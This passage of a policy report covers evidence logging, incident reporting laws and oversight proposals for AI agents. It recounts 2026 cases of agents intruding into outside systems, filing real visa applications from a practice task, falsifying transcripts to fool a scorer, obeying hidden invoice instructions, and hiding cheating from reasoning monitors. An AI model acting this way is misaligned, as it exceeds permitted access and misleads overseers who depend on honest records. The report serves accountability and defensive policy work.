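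Rerunning a task takes few tokens when it involves only one invoice. Many of the July transcripts contained several million tokens, and rerunning a task that long 1,000 times would take billions. Investigators can avoid most of that computation by restarting the agent just before the suspicious action, provided they can reconstruct the model's full input at that moment from the log.

### The model's own explanation

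The reasoning a model wrote before it acted is worth keeping, though it does not replace the reruns. It can contain a false assumption or a stated plan. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's models reasoned about cheating on a test before doing so.

A model's written reasoning is another output, produced by the same process as its actions, and it may omit what influenced the model. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. They also cite a 2025 finding that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. The provider's training methods therefore affect how far investigators can trust the reasoning, which is another reason to keep training records.

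In the invented case, the clinic's agent might have written that the supplier seemed to have changed banks, without mentioning the hidden sentence. An investigator who relied only on that reasoning would conclude that the agent had misread an ordinary invoice. The reruns show that the hidden sentence was the cause, whatever the agent wrote. The agent's written reasoning is most useful for suggesting what to change in the next reruns.

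### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties take effect along with the Act's other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for systems used in eight sensitive areas and August 2028 for regulated products.

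The Act is much less specific about what to record. Article 12 requires systems to log events relevant to spotting risks, following performance after sale and monitoring operation. It sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from street cameras. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. It has no such list for hiring systems. The logging articles do not mention agent identifiers, clock accuracy, full inputs or keeping a copy of the model.

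Six months is short for a hiring system, since a rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until others come forward. The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap, because if a hiring company rents its model, the model's provider may hold the most detailed record of what the model received and might delete it after 30 days.

Other parts of the Act help somewhat by requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market. After a serious incident, a provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This second rule protects the evidence only once someone has recognised the incident.

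None of this would apply to the three firms' agents, because paying suppliers is not one of the sensitive areas. The firms would keep whatever records their accountants, banks and contracts required, which would probably include the payments but not the prompts.

### American guidance and GovAI's proposal

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also suit businesses that deploy them. The fifth of its ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence.

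The agencies list this practice under incident response, but whether there is any evidence to collect depends on earlier preparation. They recommend sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, which creates a record outside the agent. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, so that a victim can send in the identifiers it has found. Their recommendation to run agents on single-use infrastructure helps with containment but can destroy evidence. Discarding a machine deletes any log stored only there, so the company has to copy the log elsewhere as the agent works.

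Even deciding whether an event meets the agencies' definition of an incident requires good records. They count an action as a "control incident" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, which excludes actions caused by hidden instructions or by a deliberately corrupted model. In the invented case, the clinic would need its full inputs to tell whether it had suffered a control incident, and it might need the provider's training records to tell whether someone had corrupted the model.

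More detailed standards are still being developed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. Amazon Web Services reports that customers lack logs of prompts and responses, histories of model versions and records of agents' decisions, and warns that evidence nobody collected beforehand "does not exist". Amazon sells services that would store these records, but the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, which does not, gives similar advice about prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources.

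Victims' records have the same weakness. GitHub tells business customers that some investigative tools are off by default and recommends turning them on before an incident. One tool continuously copies the customer's activity records to a separate system, where the customer can keep them longer than GitHub normally does.

GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve. This would clarify what the European rules leave vague about the preserved model and the training records, which only the developer has. It would not be enough for the three firms, because the developer does not have the banks' logs, the software companies' version histories or the firms' own error rates. A preservation law would also have to cover deployers, at least those whose agents can move money or control equipment.

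### Storage, privacy and lawsuits

Storing text costs very little. An agent task of 3 million tokens takes up about 12 megabytes, so a company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day produces about 4.4 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, keeping a full year of logs would cost about $88 a month. Screenshots cost more because an agent that takes 1,000 per task, at half a megabyte each, needs about 40 times as much space for them as for the text. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up roughly two terabytes. Storing that file is cheap, but it may be expensive to maintain software and chips that can still run it.

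Reading the records takes much more work than storing them. METR's president told Congress that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). CISA's August 2026 logging guidance for federal agencies focuses on whether they can use their logs during an attack (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*). Indexing records by agent, time and tool would help investigators more than keeping another year of unsorted text.

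Privacy is a stronger objection. A complete log of the clinic's agent would contain patients' names and treatments, and anyone who stole it would have them all. Tiered retention reduces this risk by deleting sensitive records sooner than the rest. A company might keep identifiers, times, version numbers and the names of tools for several years, but the full text for only six months. As soon as anyone suspected an incident, the company would stop deleting the relevant text.

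Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detects a violation of its usage policies. They suggest also keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. This rule is sensible because it does not depend on anyone noticing the incident in time. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible for customers whose contracts forbid any retention, and suggest restricting who qualifies for such contracts.

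A company can also encrypt the full text so that reading it requires two keys, one held by an outside trustee. Employees could not browse the log, and a thief who stole one key could not read it. Encryption offers less protection against lawsuits, since a court could order both parties to hand over their keys.

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep as few records as possible. In the US, a company generally has to preserve evidence once it expects to be sued, but it may routinely delete records before then. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days will rarely have to produce an embarrassing log. Logs can also clear a company, as the hidden sentence would clear the provider of the clinic's loss, but a company cannot know in advance whether its logs will help or hurt it. The best argument for a legal minimum is that if every provider has to keep the same records, none gains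 an advantage in court by deleting them early.

A log is also weak evidence if its owner could have edited it. In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The owner could recalculate the later fingerprints, so it should send the latest one to an outsider, such as its insurer, every day. The outsider learns nothing about the log's contents but can later prove it if someone rewrote them.

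Fingerprints reveal later changes to a log entry, but they cannot show that the entry was true when it was written. An agent that can write to its own log can add a false entry, as some agents did in July, and the fingerprints will not expose it. S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a blog post on multinational security guidance, says that agents should have no write access to logs. Darinor recommends recording from the software that connects the model to its tools, because that software handles everything the model receives and every tool call before the call takes effect.

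## Duties to report AI incidents, and what they miss

An investigator can ask for a company's logs only after learning of an incident. California and the European Union (EU) already require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will from January 1, 2027. During 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computers several times without clearly triggering any of these duties. According to GovAI, the public learned of such cases from AI companies, their victims, researchers and government evaluators, which suggests that the reporting laws have important gaps.

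### Five reporting duties compared

The state laws apply to frontier developers. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same threshold.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
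|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Probably December 2027 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
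| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has happened | As in New York | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
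| Published | Anonymised yearly summary for lawmakers, from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | The same, from 2029 | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each EU country |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

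Article 73's start date is uncertain for the same reason as registration's. The article is outside the sections that the EU postponed in 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. But providers will probably have nothing to report until those sections take effect in December 2027.

The states' definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers loss of control over a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but only if either one causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic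 risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

A high threshold makes sense for deciding when to alert a governor immediately, but it produces very little loss data. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents a year cost more than $1 million each, and one of them costs more than $1 billion. A law with a $1 million threshold would produce 1,000 reports a year, while one with a $1 billion threshold would produce only one. An insurer could learn something about causes and frequency from 1,000 reports, but almost nothing from a single report.

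The penalties also differ greatly. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $1 million for a first failure to report in New York, but up to $600 million under Article 55. New York and Illinois fine only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller developers must report but face no fine under these laws if they don't.

### The incidents of 2026

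Four cases show how long developers took to notice what their models had done, and how long they then took to tell anyone:

| Incident | Before the developer noticed | Before it told the affected party | Before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 7 days after the intrusion ended | Same day | 1 more day, though Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion by unknown agents |
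| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | No firm date | About a month | Public by September 23 |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies during an outside lab's test | No firm date | No firm date | Nearly two months |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | About two months | From late September to early October | Public by October 9 |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google disclosed the Gemini case only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

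Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. California officials took the same view of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to GovAI. Nobody died, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because some of the agents falsified their transcripts. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. The officials therefore seem to have read the definition correctly, and the problem lies more with the definition itself.

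Even with a lower threshold, a 72-hour deadline would have saved about a week at most in Philadelphia. The tip arrived in July, but the 72 hours would have started only in late September, when Anthropic found out about it. Counting from when the developer finds out also gives companies some reason not to look too hard. To shorten the delay between July and September, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents and review what the monitoring finds.

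The Medicare case is different because OpenAI already knew. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a report almost four weeks earlier, and an unfinished investigation would not have excused a delay, since all three states let a developer amend its first report. However, the report would have gone to American state officials. Neither the state reporting rules nor Article 73 requires a developer to notify the organisation that its model harmed. This is a serious omission because the victim needs to know so that it can change its passwords.

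In a case like the Gemini one, the lab running the test may well know about a break-in before the developer does, but the state laws require only the developer to report it. The lab could use the channel that each state must provide for the public, but this would be risky because the lab depends on developers for work. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation if they report.

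California's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If officials judge the other cases as they judged the Hugging Face case, the summary could leave out all the best-known incidents of 2026. Large developers must also send the states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. These risk summaries might mention an escape, but they describe what a company thinks could happen and don't have to list actual incidents.

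### The first test of the EU's rules

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying private code from a company does not obviously fit any of these. Fischer and Presta point out that the European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

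The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the Office's enquiry on October 14. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the Office had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers cited in the same article argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests. That argument matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran on an unreleased research model. If it succeeds, developers could avoid the reporting duty for the models they know least about.

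*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month. A formal case might settle what Article 55 covers, but it might not establish why the agents acted as they did, because the EU's rules, as GovAI notes, do not require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons with one another.

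### Control incidents and near misses in US guidance

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an escaped agent. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force then assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a federal process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to officials.

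The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance, which defines incidents by what the agent did rather than by how much harm followed. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

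The definitions would probably apply like this:

| Event | Under the federal guidance | Under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take administrator-level control of an internal service in July | Control incident | Probably not reportable |
| An Anthropic model, told to fill in a practice form, files 20 visa applications on the real State Department website | Control incident | Not reportable |
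| A monitored gateway blocks an agent's attempt to reach a forbidden website | Near miss | Not reportable |
| An agent obeys an attacker's hidden instruction and pays the attacker | Not a control incident, because the attacker instructed it | Not reportable unless the harm is catastrophic |

The visa applications Hoefer describes are a good argument for the broader definition. The department processed none of them, so a law based on harm would not cover the episode. But the model had crossed from a practice environment into a live government system, and next time it might submit a form that transfers money.

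Companies largely decide for themselves which incidents are "significant". It is unclear, for example, whether an agent reading one file it should not have opened would qualify, so two companies could apply the same definition and report very different numbers. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list common severity scores as future work. Until common scores exist, one developer's count can't be reliably compared with another's.

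The guidance also includes practices for contacting affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. State law could make it partly binding. All three state laws let officials designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. If a developer then chooses to follow the federal standard, breaking it violates state law. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces this provision from California's SB 53. Michael's process might qualify, depending on its deadlines and requirements.

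### How aviation collects confessions

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

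The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

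The person filing a report writes their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone that person with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. They also remove names, companies and other identifying details from the report. The anonymized report goes into a public database, and NASA sends out alerts about urgent hazards. Reports of accidents and crimes do not get this protection.

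The FAA also offers limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension as long as the pilot filed a report within ten days and has not been found in violation during the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. The FAA can still record the violation and prove it with evidence from elsewhere, such as radar data. In effect, the pilot gets some protection without giving the FAA anything it did not already have.

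Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how often something happens. Suppose 1,000 crews misread a certain chart one year and 5 percent of them report it, giving NASA 50 reports. The next year only 800 crews misread it, but a union campaign raises the reporting rate to 10 percent. NASA now receives 80 reports, 60 percent more than the year before, even though 20 percent fewer crews made the mistake. Immunity also skews the reports towards events that could lead to someone losing a licence. And once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions.

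### Proposals for AI

CSIS wants NIST to build a two-track incident database modelled on NASA's system. It considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one on which the others depend. Aviation also has two tracks. Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them, while NASA collects voluntary reports of less serious events. If NIST copied this division, only the compulsory track could be used to estimate how often losses occur, as CSIS hopes to do, and only with data on how much AI is used. The voluntary track would be better for finding hazards that nobody had thought of.

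AI incident reports would be harder to keep anonymous than aviation reports. A report from an unnamed pilot could come from any of several hundred thousand people. The White House's September accord on advanced AI had six company signatories, so a reader who knew only that one of them had filed a report would have a one in six chance of guessing which. Details such as the type of test would often reveal which company it was.

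Removing identifying details from the reports would also remove the details needed for attribution. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their evidence through credentials, a storage account and a host name, all of which an analyst would delete to protect the reporter. An AI reporting body should therefore compare the identifiers in new reports with those it already holds before removing them from the published version. It would have to keep the identifiers for a year or two, which would make it a more attractive target for theft and legal demands than NASA, which no longer holds the names because its analysts send them back.

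GovAI would require reports of near misses, and would include incidents during training, testing and internal use. These rules would have covered every OpenAI warning sign before the Hugging Face intrusion. The difficulty is the number of reports. If a developer runs 10 million test tasks a month and its safeguards stop an agent from exceeding its limits in one of every 10,000, it would have to report 1,000 near misses a month. No office could investigate them all, and staff might miss the important one.

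The developer could instead report the worst near misses in full and give monthly totals for the rest, along with the number of tasks it ran. In this example, the rate would be 100 near misses per million tasks. NASA cannot calculate such a rate from its voluntary reports, but an AI developer can count both its tasks and the attempts its monitors catch. The rate would exclude attempts the monitors missed and would rise when a developer improved its monitoring, so a regulator should not punish a company simply for reporting a higher rate.

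GovAI also wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. Under its proposal, developers would plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they did and share the lessons with other companies. Unlike the researchers who examined the Hugging Face intrusion, an investigator with legal powers would not need the company's consent. The NTSB is the obvious model, but an AI version would need staff who understand how companies train models, and they may be hard to hire because those companies pay them very well.

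Matias and Zhang object that most of these rules still cover only the largest developers. New York's law identifies frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by how independently a system acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. By that standard, a small model with access to a hospital's drug orders is riskier than a large one that writes poems. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, not just from developers.

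This is a strong argument, and the Gemini case supports it even for a model from one of the largest companies. The main drawback is duplicate reports. If the developer, the deployer, the payment company and the victim each report the same wrong payment, one incident will be counted as four unless the reports share an identifier. Small firms would also struggle with long forms. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and common standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. They also warn anyone relying on those reports that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this yet.

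### Candid reports and the public's right to know

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that this information would be just as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company. So company lawyers are likely to remove the most instructive sentences, or advise staff not to write them.

The state laws only partly protect companies that report. They exempt incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist cannot demand a copy from the state, but the reporting sections do not stop a plaintiff from asking a court to order the company to produce its copy. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report and is also the only official who can sue for the penalty. Aviation separated those two roles because pilots would not report to their own regulator.

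GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, rules that shield a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly. It is hard to decide which mistakes should qualify. Aviation's immunity excludes deliberate violations. In June, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity in a security test and let the test continue. That was probably a misjudgement rather than a deliberate breach, but a safe harbour that removed every penalty for it would also reward companies for ignoring warnings and reporting the incident later.

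The case against secrecy is that people outside the company bear some of the harm. Philadelphia's police needed to know that the tip was false, and Australians could reasonably expect to be told that an AI agent had entered a government health portal. Customers and insurers also cannot choose between developers using a summary that names none of them. Voluntary disclosure has worked better than one might expect, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts. But companies may not keep disclosing voluntarily, because one that publishes its failures may look worse than a competitor that keeps quiet.

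When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates an airline accident, it names the airline and states the probable cause in a public report, but American law bars anyone from using that report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims' families can still sue, using the wreckage, the maintenance records and the factual material that investigators gathered. A similar rule for AI incidents would stop a company's candid analysis from being used as evidence in such lawsuits, while leaving its activity logs available to a court.

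That suggests different rules depending on whether the agent entered someone else's system. If it did, the developer should tell the victim within days, and the public should eventually learn the developer's name. If the agent never left the developer's own systems, a confidential report and an anonymous published summary are probably enough. Companies would be tempted to classify doubtful cases as internal, so the body receiving the reports would need the power to check the logs, and a company that knowingly misclassified an incident should lose its protection.
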